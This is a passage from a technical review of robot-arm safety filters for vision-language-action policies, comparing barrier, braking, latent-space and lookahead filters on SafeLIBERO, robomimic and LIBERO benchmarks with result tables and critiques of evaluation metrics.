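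VLPSA comes close to meeting most of these assumptions but still collided in 8.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes. Wilkinson and colleagues give three explanations. First, even noiseless simulated cameras cannot show an obstacle that is out of view. Second, a held object can slip in the gripper and no longer fit its bounding volume. Third, when the arm touches one of MuJoCo's invisible collision shapes, the contact forces push it off its commanded motion, which can carry the visible part of the arm into the obstacle. Their proof assumes that the joints move at exactly the commanded velocities, so it extends to a real arm only as far as the arm's low-level controller can follow those commands.

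### Parts of the arm outside the model

Agarwal varied how many parts of the arm the filter guarded while keeping perception and control the same. In the static scenes, adding ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm to the one for the gripper cut collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. When he also gave the filter exact obstacle geometry and motion, the same change cut them from 21.94% to 14.44%. Better coverage and better perception each prevented some collisions that the other did not, and guarding more of the arm helped slightly more when the filter had an accurate obstacle position.

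The remaining 14.44% must have other causes. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, although they rarely risk hitting SafeLIBERO's obstacles. The shield also has to estimate how the forearm will move. The arm has seven joints, but a gripper motion has six components (three for movement and three for rotation), so many combinations of joint velocities produce the same gripper motion. Agarwal's barrier program assumes the combination with the smallest joint velocities. The simulated controller can use a different one, and the forearm then doesn't follow the motion that the program checked.

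*Your Model Already Knows* raises a related problem for filters that guard only the gripper. These filters adjust the gripper command and leave the joints to a separate controller, so even the gripper is safe only to within that controller's tracking error. Protecting the whole arm would require either a model of the controller or a filter that acts directly on the joints, as VLPSA does.

### Obstacles that move

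If the obstacle moves, h can fall even while the robot stands still. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from the carton and α is 10 per second, so the barrier condition lets the clearance shrink at up to 0.2 m/s. If the carton approaches at 0.05 m/s, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.15 m/s. At a clearance of 5 mm, the carton's motion alone reaches the limit, and any closer than that the gripper has to retreat. VLPSA includes the obstacle's motion in its constraint. Agarwal's shield updates the obstacle's position but has no term for its velocity, so between updates it would let the gripper approach at the full 0.2 m/s. A stationary gripper would also satisfy the shield's constraint while the carton ran into it.

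Agarwal tested the shield in a benchmark built from SafeLIBERO scenes, with obstacles that follow a programmed path at 50 mm/s. In three "escape" conditions, the obstacle travels 50, 150 or 300 mm in one direction and stays there. In the other three, it moves back and forth over 300 mm, circles with a radius of 25 mm, or remains in place. Each condition has 624 episodes, from 48 starting states in each of 13 scenes. A collision means the obstacle was displaced more than 1 mm from its programmed position. The table compares the unfiltered policy π0.5 with AEGIS, which fits the obstacle once at the start of the episode, and with the shield, which tracks it.

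| Obstacle motion | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, AEGIS | Collisions, shield | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, AEGIS | Safe success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% | 14.74% | 51.60% | 52.40% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% | 23.88% | 39.42% | 44.07% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% | 39.58% | 37.50% | 49.04% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% | 42.15% | 46.63% | 56.41% |
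| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% | 37.18% | 43.91% | 51.92% |
| Circle, 25 mm | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% | 18.59% | 50.32% | 48.72% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% | 29.35% | 44.90% | 50.43% |

The averages include the stationary condition. Across the five conditions in which the obstacle moves, the shield lowers collisions from 62.1% to 28.5%, and AEGIS lowers them to 38.3%. Motion makes the task easier for the unfiltered policy in every case, because the obstacle starts in the way and then moves out of it. The shield therefore has fewer collisions to prevent when the obstacle moves. It lowers the collision rate by 62 percentage points when the obstacle is stationary, but by only 24 when the obstacle moves 300 mm away.

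AEGIS does almost as well as the shield when the obstacle stays still. Its collision rate nearly doubles when the obstacle moves 50 mm, because the gripper avoids the old position and can swerve into the new one. When the obstacle moves 150 mm, the policy completes slightly fewer tasks safely with AEGIS than with no filter. A barrier around the obstacle's old position can obstruct the robot without protecting anything. Averaged over all six conditions, the shield's collision rate is significantly lower than that of AEGIS, but the difference in safe success is not statistically significant.

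### Errors in the obstacle's position

In the condition with a 300 mm escape, Agarwal replaced parts of the camera-based perception with exact values from the simulator to find out which parts reduce protection. The shield normally tracks the obstacle by optical flow, which measures how a set of pixels shifts between images. It uses this shift to move the centre of the original ellipsoid and keeps the ellipsoid's shape fixed.

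| Obstacle information | Collision rate | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 67.63% | 42.15% |
| Camera estimate, frozen at the start | 30.29% | 58.81% | 45.51% |
| Repeated detection from camera images | 30.13% | 58.97% | 45.83% |
| Camera estimate, tracked by optical flow | 22.44% | 64.58% | 56.41% |
| Camera estimate of shape, exact motion | 20.19% | 68.59% | 60.90% |
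| Exact shape and motion | 18.43% | 65.87% | 60.10% |

With exact obstacle information, the shield lowers the collision rate by 27.6 percentage points. With cameras and tracking, it lowers the rate by 23.6 points (85% of that reduction), and with a frozen estimate by 15.7 points (57%). Perfect perception in this test would prevent only about 4 more collisions per 100 episodes, and 18 would remain. Most of the collisions that get past the complete shield therefore have some cause other than a wrong obstacle estimate.

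Repeated detection was no better than a frozen estimate. To avoid switching to another object, the program accepts a new detection only if it lies within 50 mm of the last accepted position. Once the obstacle has moved farther than that, the program rejects even correct detections. It accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes. In stationary scenes, repeated detection raised collisions by 8.81 points because the fitted shape varied from one image to the next.

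Part of the gap between the frozen and tracked estimates may come from the words the detector searches for. The frozen version used the benchmark's original description of the obstacle, while the tracked version in the table used a name from a vision-language model. A separate sweep of update intervals removed this difference by using the original description throughout. When the tracker updated the position every 1 to 20 control steps, the collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84%, still 5 to 8 points below the rate with the frozen estimate. At intervals of 40 and 80 steps it rose to 28.37% and 29.97%, and nearly all the benefit of tracking was gone.

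At 20 steps per second, an obstacle moving at 50 mm/s covers 12.5 mm in 5 steps and 50 mm in 20. Optical flow misplaced the obstacle by about 49 mm at every update rate, so measuring more often could not help much. But this result depends on the obstacle's speed. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s would cover 125 mm in 5 steps, so an update interval that was harmless here would leave the barrier far behind the hand. The tracker also assumes that the obstacle stays at its original height and doesn't rotate much, so it would have trouble with a bottle that someone picks up and tilts.

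Agarwal also measured how position error affects protection. On the static benchmark, shifting only the ellipsoid preserved 92.0% of the reduction in collisions at an error of 25 mm and 72.6% at 50 mm. Moving the obstacle away from a fixed ellipsoid preserved 82.1% at 25 mm and only 27.6% at 50 mm. The separation between obstacle and ellipsoid is the same in both tests, so separation alone doesn't determine the loss. For comparison, the median error of the shield's initial fit was 20.8 mm.

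A consistent mistake can also go unnoticed in an average. Replacing a corrected description of the obstacle with the name from the vision-language model left the collision rate at 22.44%. But in six episodes, under 1% of this benchmark, the model produced the same plausible but incorrect phrase, and the shield guarded the wrong object. In a kitchen where the misnamed object was always present, this error could happen every time.

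### When no action satisfies the constraints

A barrier proof also requires the quadratic program to have a solution at every step. With one obstacle, one ellipsoid and no limit on the robot's speed, one nearly always exists. Each additional body part, obstacle or speed limit adds a constraint, and the constraints can conflict. If one obstacle approaches the gripper from the left and another approaches the forearm from the right, the arm may not be able to move away from both fast enough.

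If no action satisfies the constraints in Agarwal's program, his implementation records the event and executes the nominal action unfiltered. He doesn't report how often this happened, so its contribution to the remaining collisions is unknown. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* triggers an emergency stop instead. Stopping is usually safer near a carton, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because an arm needs time to brake and a moving obstacle can still hit it.

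Even when a solution exists, the robot holds it for a whole control step while the clearance and the safe speed keep changing. The 20-per-second calculation in the first section showed that a large α can permit contact within one step. Agarwal lists this among the differences between his shield and its theory, along with estimated geometry, approximate link motion and periodic updates. He concludes that each step certifies the barrier conditions only for the latest estimate of the obstacle's position, and he presents the drop in collisions as an empirical result.

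### Finding the target in the policy's attention

All these filters need to know which objects the robot is supposed to touch. AEGIS queries a vision-language model once, at the start of the episode, because the query takes too long to repeat at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* gets this information from the VLA itself. Models like π0.5 contain many attention heads, small components that assign weights to patches of the camera image while the model computes its next actions. The researchers recorded every head during four episodes from the Spatial family and measured how much weight each put on the object that the robot was about to reach for or place something on. They chose the head with the highest score (the third in layer 12) and used it in all later tests without retraining the policy.

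At the start of an episode, a segmentation network outlines the movable objects and the program fits an ellipsoid to each one. At every later step, it updates only the ellipsoids' centres. It then adds up the chosen head's attention on each object over the most recent steps and divides the sum by the object's area in the image, which gives an attention density that doesn't favour large objects. The object with the highest density becomes the target, and the barrier filter treats everything else as an obstacle. If the difference between the two highest densities is too small, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the target. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The complete filter, with tracking, takes about 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step.

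The paper adds a Level III to SafeLIBERO in which obstacles move "adversarially". In practice, each obstacle travels along a straight line between two points for 30 control steps, or 1.5 seconds, and then stops. It does not respond to what the robot does. The baseline is a barrier around one obstacle, whose position comes from the simulator at the start and is never updated. Averaging the four task families gives:

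| Level III | Collision rate | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Attention-guided filter | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

The 43% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the percentage-point difference in collision rates between the last two rows. In the Goal family, the fixed barrier did not reduce collisions, which occurred in 90.5% of episodes with it and 90.0% without a filter.

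The gain should not be credited entirely to attention, because the attention-guided filter also tracks every object at every step, while the baseline tracks none. A filter that tracked the obstacle but identified it with a single query at the start might do nearly as well, since the obstacle's identity doesn't change when it moves. The paper doesn't test such a filter. Its results for the two static levels are more informative about attention, because tracking matters little there. On those levels, the attention-guided filter had collisions in 27.4% of episodes and safe success in 56.8%, compared with 20.8% and 59.4% for the baseline. Since the baseline had the obstacle's true position, this is a respectable result for a method that relies on cameras and a single attention head.

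The filter did worst on Long tasks at Level II, with collisions in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the baseline. One possible reason is that attention is least reliable when the policy is performing poorly. Across 80 Long episodes, a randomly chosen successful episode had higher early attention density on the target than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. Episodes with low attention on the target are thus more likely to fail, and the filter is presumably also more likely to misidentify the target in them. The barrier covers only the gripper, and the paper describes it as a practical safety margin without a formal certificate.

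### How a filter takes the policy into unfamiliar states

A filter can meet every condition of a barrier proof and still leave the policy unable to finish its task, because the proof covers collisions but not task completion. The policy learned from demonstrations that didn't require avoiding obstacles such as a milk carton. When a filter pushes the gripper aside, the next camera image may differ from anything in those demonstrations. The policy may then respond poorly and move the robot even further from familiar states. One example of this problem, known as distribution shift, is the unusually high gripper positions that AEGIS sometimes produced in SafeLIBERO.

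A barrier filter intervenes often enough for distribution shift to matter. Agarwal found that his shield changed about a quarter of all control steps. The policy computes actions in chunks of ten and receives no information about the changes until its next query, so later actions in a chunk start from positions that the unfiltered actions would not have reached. Averaged over all six conditions of his benchmark, including the stationary one, safe failures rose from 5.0% of episodes without a filter to 22.3% with the shield. The filter probably blocked a usable plan in some of these episodes, so the increase is an upper limit on the effect of distribution shift.

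Agarwal found further evidence for this when he shortened π0.5's input and halved the number of refinement steps it uses to generate a chunk, to make it run faster on a laptop. Without the shield, these changes did not significantly affect task success or safe success in the 300 mm escape condition. With the shield, task success fell by 4.17 points and safe success by 3.53, both statistically significant, while collisions barely changed. A likely explanation is that small inaccuracies matter more once the filter has moved the robot away from its usual path.

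### Filters that keep to the policy's path

Some researchers try to reduce distribution shift by changing how the filter intervenes. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use action masking, which restricts the policy to actions that meet the safety constraint. Their method needs no extra training data and can be transferred to a different arm with a model that computes each link's position from the joint angles. Beaudin and colleagues report that, in simulated and physical tests with several robots and policies, the method reduced task performance less than existing safeguards did and the results agreed with their formal guarantees.

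In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) let the filter change only the robot's speed. Their method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory and slows or stops the arm along it if something gets too close. The robot then passes only through positions the policy intended. For this to work, a pause must not give the policy unfamiliar inputs. The policy therefore receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs are the same whether the arm is stopped or moving through the same position.

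PACS checks safety by set-based reachability. It calculates the region the robot could occupy during a given interval, allowing for a limited error in following the trajectory. It does the same for each object, using the object's measured position, the possible measurement error, the sensor delay, and limits on the object's speed and acceleration. If the robot's region doesn't overlap an object's, the two can't collide as long as those limits hold. If, hypothetically, a hand's position is known to within 2 cm, the hand can move at up to 1 m/s, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand could be anywhere within 32 cm of its measured position by the time the arm stops. The arm has to slow down if its path enters that region.

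At each safety step, PACS checks a short piece of the intended trajectory followed by a complete stop along the same path. If both are safe, the robot executes the short piece, and the stop just checked remains available. If either is unsafe, the robot carries out the stop from the previous check. As long as the robot starts with a safe stop available, it always has one, so PACS avoids the case where a barrier program has no solution. PACS also needs only known bounds on errors, rather than an exact state. The guarantee still fails if a sensor misses an object or a person moves faster than the assumed limit.

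PACS can apply two different safety rules. One requires the arm to be at rest before any contact can occur. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. Römer and colleagues tested both in simulation on three tasks from the robomimic suite: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. They added a sphere that moves across the table in fixed patterns. The reported figures are task success rates.

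| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct gripper control | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No filter, PACS trajectories | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS on single actions, rest before contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS on single actions, limited impact energy | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS on chunks, rest before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
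| PACS on chunks, limited impact energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking had almost no effect on average task success, which was 70% when the same trajectories ran without the filter. Planning over whole chunks added 28 percentage points compared with planning one action at a time. Most of the drop in success from the original policy occurs before any braking. Römer and colleagues attribute it to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which matter most in the high-precision Square task.

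The 68-point advantage over the barrier filter probably overstates the general difference. In SafeLIBERO, π0.5 still completed the task in more than half of all episodes with AEGIS or VLPSA, far above 4%. The robomimic trials used a different policy, a different barrier filter (developed for robotic food preparation), and an obstacle that kept moving through the workspace. Römer and colleagues attribute the barrier filter's failures to distribution shift, but they report no measure of how far the simulated robot strayed from the training data, so poor tuning for these tasks could also have contributed. They also label each method safe or unsafe without reporting the number of violations. The simulated results therefore test whether PACS preserves task success, while its safety guarantee rests on the proof.

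Keeping to the intended path also has a drawback that doesn't appear in tests with a moving sphere, because the sphere eventually rolls away and the arm can continue. If a milk carton stands between the bowl and the plate, a filter that only brakes would hold the arm in front of it until time ran out, unless the policy proposed another route. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave static ones to future work. In a SafeLIBERO scene with an obstacle in the robot's path, a barrier filter can steer the gripper around it, but risks taking the policy into states outside its training data.

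## How learned danger predictors are tested

A barrier filter needs a formula for the distance between the robot and whatever it must avoid. No convenient formula predicts whether an open bag will spill or a stack of blocks will topple, though both are easy to recognise in a photograph. Some filters therefore learn from examples which situations are dangerous. The learned predictor in such a filter must both recognise danger and pick out an action that avoids it. Most published tests measure how well the predictor recognises danger, and a good result is weak evidence that it can pick out a safe action.

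### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a latent safety filter in three stages. They first train a world model on recorded robot data. Its encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action. They then label recorded images as failures or non-failures and train a classifier l(z) that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. In the last stage, reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions produces a value function that approximately satisfies

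V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

V is the reachability value from the first section, computed with a learned classifier instead of a measured clearance. It turns negative once a failure is unavoidable. In one simulated sequence, the arm jostles two blocks, which start to wobble at step 14 and lie on the table by step 28. The classifier flags only the last image, but V is already negative at step 14.

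During an episode, the filter uses the world model to predict the state that the nominal action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the nominal action. Otherwise, a second learned policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, chooses the action for that step. The training data doesn't need to include demonstrations of recovery, but it must include some failures, because the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict.

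Nakamura and colleagues highlight two results in their introduction, an F1 score of 0.984 and a 63.6% reduction in failures. They come from different tasks, and neither is simulated manipulation. The F1 score belongs to a simulated car that drives at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. This problem has only three state variables, so the researchers could compute the true value function on a grid and check the learned one against it:

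| | Classified safe | Classified unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 75.9% | 2.1% |
| Truly unsafe | 0.3% | 21.7% |

F1 is 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). From the same table, it is 1.518 / 1.542 = 0.984 when safe states are the positive class and 0.948 when unsafe states are. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could. This is good evidence that the method works when the training data cover the problem well. When the researchers removed all right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

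The 63.6% figure comes from a physical arm lifting an open bag of sweets, where spills fell from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. The improvement was smaller in the simulated manipulation test, where an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch and tilt but not knock over. Over 50 starting layouts, the filter lowered failures from 18 (36%) to 10 (20%) and raised safe success from 64% to 80%, with no unfinished episodes. The policy's training had already included a penalty for toppling blocks. With an alternative filter based on estimated risk, 28% of episodes ended in failure at one threshold. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22% but left 70% of episodes unfinished.

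### Situations missing from the training data

A world model can make confident but wrong predictions about situations it wasn't trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with the simulated car. When the car drives into a hazard absent from the training data, the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe position. A filter that relies on this prediction would allow the move.

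Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. Several networks, trained separately, each predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same random outcome, the two terms cancel and u is zero, so ordinary randomness does not count as unfamiliarity. If the networks disagree, u is large. The safety margin then becomes

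min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the largest tolerated uncertainty. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the value function also steers the robot away from actions that would later lead into unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known error rate. If both of its error settings are 5%, a new trajectory of the familiar kind has at least a 95% chance of keeping u below the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will notice an unfamiliar hazard, and predictions can be wrong in familiar situations too. In a car test where the hazard never appeared in training, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but 43% when the threshold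 was raised by 0.3.

The manipulation test uses a stack of three blocks. The arm has to pull out the middle one while the top one stays on the stack. Each row covers 1,000 random starting states:

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
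| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the original latent filter's, but its rate of safe success was only 4 points higher. An increase in unfinished episodes accounted for most of the drop in failures, as also happened when barrier filters protected more of the arm. UNISafe overrode more than a third of the policy's actions, five times as many as the original filter. One episode in five still ended in failure, even though the filter was trained on 3,000 trajectories of the same task.

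### Constraints given in words

Each of these filters learns a single definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The vision-language part of π0.5 processes the camera images, the text and the arm's state together, and the filter averages its output into a list of 2,048 numbers. A safety critic, a network that estimates how safe an action is, then scores the nominal action. If the score is too low, the filter samples alternatives from a learned safety policy and generates others by making small random changes to the nominal action. It executes the passing alternative closest to the nominal action.

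The simulation tests use 50 scenes per task. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal region, and in Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table. Each scene contains three objects, and the constraint names one or two of them. The comparison includes separate filters for each object and versions that receive privileged state instead of images.

| | Safe Grab, collisions | Safe Grab, task success | Safe Wipe, collisions | Safe Wipe, dirt removed |
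|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Privileged state, one filter per object | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% |
| Privileged state, shared filter | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Images, one filter per object | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| Images and text, shared filter | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

When the filter used images and text, the number of Safe Wipe episodes with collisions fell from 42 to 36, but the share of dirt removed fell by nine tenths. In Safe Grab, the filter prevented more collisions, but task success dropped from 100% to 40%. Based on the reported rates, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

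Tabbara and colleagues suggest that averaging the network's output may discard spatial detail. This could explain part of the problem in Safe Wipe, where privileged state helped. But in Safe Grab the shared filter had the same collision rate with exact object positions as with images, so better perception alone would probably not lower that rate. The learned critic or the safety policy must also be making mistakes.

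The filter responds to the text to some extent. In further Safe Grab runs, where the controller steered the arm toward one of two objects, the arm touched that object in 26% of runs when the constraint named it and in 74% when it did not. With objects not seen in training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared. The filter was more successful in a third task, where the text named the next block to grasp. In the three-block version, it kept the order correct in 80% of scenes, but the arm completed the stack in 52%.

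The critic learned from distances measured in the simulator, so its training labels were exact. Labels for spills or breakages would have to come from another source, possibly a vision-language model. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 images without one. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 76% of the time but recognised only 56% of the failures. Several others classified nearly every image as safe, which gave them an accuracy of about 50% on this balanced set but would give them about 95% on a set in which 95% of images were safe.

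### TAIL-Safe and the AUROC score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that does not depend on the proportion of failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as one half. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not require a threshold.

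*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a filter that predicts whether a policy will fail its task. "Unsafe" here means likely to fail the task, whether or not anything would be damaged. The filter combines three scores: whether the target is in the camera's view, whether it resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the lowest combined score the robot will get if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If Q is negative, the filter changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps.

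Ahmed and Begum collected failures without risking a robot by reconstructing their workspace with Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a 3D scene that can be rendered from any viewpoint. They ran about 500 episodes per task in this scene, shifting objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30 degrees, and adding noise. In the simulated test of 200 episodes per condition, success rose from 20.0% to 100% on picking up a sweet and from 23.3% to 100% on moving an object into a bowl.

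These results warrant some caution because the reconstruction reproduces how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but not friction or contact forces, so an object cannot slip out of the gripper as it might in reality. Ahmed and Begum found that 8% of the grasps that failed on the physical robot succeeded in the reconstruction. The 23.3% figure also does not correspond to a whole number of successes in 200 episodes, so the rate or the sample size must have been misreported.

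It is also unclear whether the AUROC test was independent of the training data. The project page by Ahmed and Begum describes 270 held-out episodes, 152 safe and 118 unsafe, but the paper's appendix lists the same counts for the data used to train the network that combines the three scores. If these are the same episodes, the test partly measures how well the filter fits its training data. The warning time is also uncertain, because one passage gives 410 milliseconds before failure and another gives 23 milliseconds, which is less than half a control step and would leave no time for a correction.

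### Recognising danger and choosing an action

A danger predictor can have a high AUROC on properly held-out data even if it can't distinguish safe from dangerous actions in the same state. Suppose a policy proposes ten candidate actions in each of two states. In state A, the gripper is right next to the milk carton, and nine of the candidates would hit it. In state B, the carton is far away, and only one would. A predictor that scores only the state gives every candidate in A a danger score of 0.9 and every candidate in B a score of 0.1.

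Pooled over both states, there are ten unsafe and ten safe candidates, which make 100 pairs:

| Unsafe candidate from | Safe candidate from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 | 81 |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | ½ | 4.5 |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | ½ | 4.5 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90 / 100 = 0.90. All the scores within each state are tied, so the within-state AUROC is 0.50. A filter that used this predictor to choose a candidate in state A would pick at random and hit the carton nine times out of ten, although a safe candidate was available.

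A predictor can also rank candidates perfectly within each state and still have a low pooled AUROC. If it gave the safe and unsafe candidates scores of 1 and 2 in state A, and 3 and 4 in state B, its pooled AUROC would be only 0.19. A filter could use these scores to choose a safe candidate in either state, but not to detect when the robot was in danger. A filter that stops the robot mainly needs detection across states, while one that selects among candidates needs ranking within a state. A latent filter also needs ranking within a state when its safety policy looks for the action with the highest value.

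### A lookahead filter with a perfect world model

In a single-author workshop paper, Bolla measured detection and ranking separately. He started with the lookahead filter from the first section, which tries out each candidate chunk in an exact copy of the simulation. No model could forecast better, so the filter's performance is an upper limit for this method of selection. He counted an episode as unsafe if it exceeded limits on displaced objects, contact force, tilt or self-collision, which came mostly from the benchmark SafeVLA-Bench.

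The trials cover π0.5 and two other VLAs, π0-FAST and SmolVLA. LIBERO-Plus is a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and conditions.

| Policy and tasks | Paired episodes | Gain in safe episodes (points) | Made safe | Made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 | 46 | 0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 | 50 | 3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 | 64 | 1 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 | 122 | 7 |
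| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 | 74 | 0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus Spatial | 210 | 15.7 | 33 | 0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus 10 | 210 | 25.7 | 55 | 1 |
| π0.5, three RoboCasa tasks | 107 | 30.8 | 33 | 0 |

The gains on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus range from 11.5 to 25.7 points. The filter rarely made a safe episode unsafe, and it departed from π0.5's nominal chunk at fewer than 5% of decisions. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's task success fell from 88% to 83%, but safe success rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. The RoboCasa result depends largely on one coffee-machine task, which accounts for 24 of the 33 episodes the filter made safe and which π0.5 completed in only about one episode in ten.

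### Learned critics that detect but barely rank

Bolla then trained six safety critics to predict whether a chunk would cause a violation. The simulator labelled all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate chunk along with exact object positions, images or the policy's internal features. The sixth received only the state, like the predictor in the example above.

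The five critics had a pooled AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864 on layouts they had not trained on. The critic that saw only the state also reached 0.864, so seeing the candidates did not improve the best pooled score. Bolla tested ranking on 289 contested decisions, where some of the 16 candidates are safe and others are not. The five critics had an average within-decision AUROC of only 0.551 to 0.560 on these decisions. When the nominal chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice, but it was still far worse than the exact simulator.

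Models that predict the future explicitly did little better. A learned dynamics model had a within-decision AUROC of 0.571, and a latent world model scored about 0.45. Cosmos Policy generates video predictions of the future along with its actions. These predictions misplaced disturbed objects by a median of 6.5 mm, while assuming that the objects would not move gave an error of 5.8 mm.

The main reservation is that only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) were contested, meaning that they included both a safe and an unsafe action in the same state, and all of these came from one policy. The other decisions teach a critic little about ranking. Changing the training objective to reward correct ranking did not help, nor did giving the contested decisions more weight. But retraining with all the contested decisions instead of a quarter of them improved ranking slightly, so a much larger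 and more varied set might improve it further. The results show that these critics cannot replace the simulator, but not that learned critics in general cannot rank actions.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for task success. It ran 16 candidates from Cosmos Policy at each of 48 RoboCasa states and followed each to the end of the episode. In 42 states, all 16 candidates succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. In the other six, always choosing a successful candidate would have raised overall success from 68.9% to 79.2%. In those six states, the policy's own value estimate had an average within-state AUROC of 0.54, and two scores based on the predicted images had 0.40. Six states are too few to establish how well any of these scores ranks candidates, but selection also missed most of the possible gain in a second set of 64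 states.

*ALOE* (2026) trains a critic to evaluate individual actions, tests its rankings under matched states, and concludes that the critic does more than track general progress on the task. Because the critic estimates task value rather than safety, this result is a reason to try similar training on safety critics, but not evidence that it would work.

### How accurate the world model's state must be

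A physical robot has no exact copy of its surroundings, so Bolla added errors to the positions of objects that the robot was not touching. In one set of saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, a median error of 2.35 mm barely reduced detection of unsafe nominal chunks (AUROC 0.95). But the share of contested decisions at which the filter chose a safe candidate fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for random choice.

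In complete episodes, a median position error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, though the LIBERO-10 estimate is imprecise enough that the true loss could be zero. Part of the loss comes from how the filter counts violations. It counts an object as disturbed once the object has moved 5 mm from its starting position. If the error alone puts the object past that limit, the filter treats the violation as already committed and stops warning about that object. When Bolla shifted the reference position by the same error, so that the error affected only the motion forecast, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

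Barrier filters tolerated much larger errors in Agarwal's tests, where they retained 92% of their reduction in collisions when the obstacle's ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm. The two measures differ, but the contrast makes sense because a barrier filter keeps a margin around the whole obstacle, whereas a lookahead filter has to predict whether a particular movement will nudge an object by a few millimetres. When Bolla counted every type of violation on LIBERO-Spatial, a median error of 0.01 mm reduced correct choices from 100% to 82%. Some of the exact simulator's advantage therefore depends on precision that no camera could provide. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction harmed selection more than a position error of 9.42 mm.

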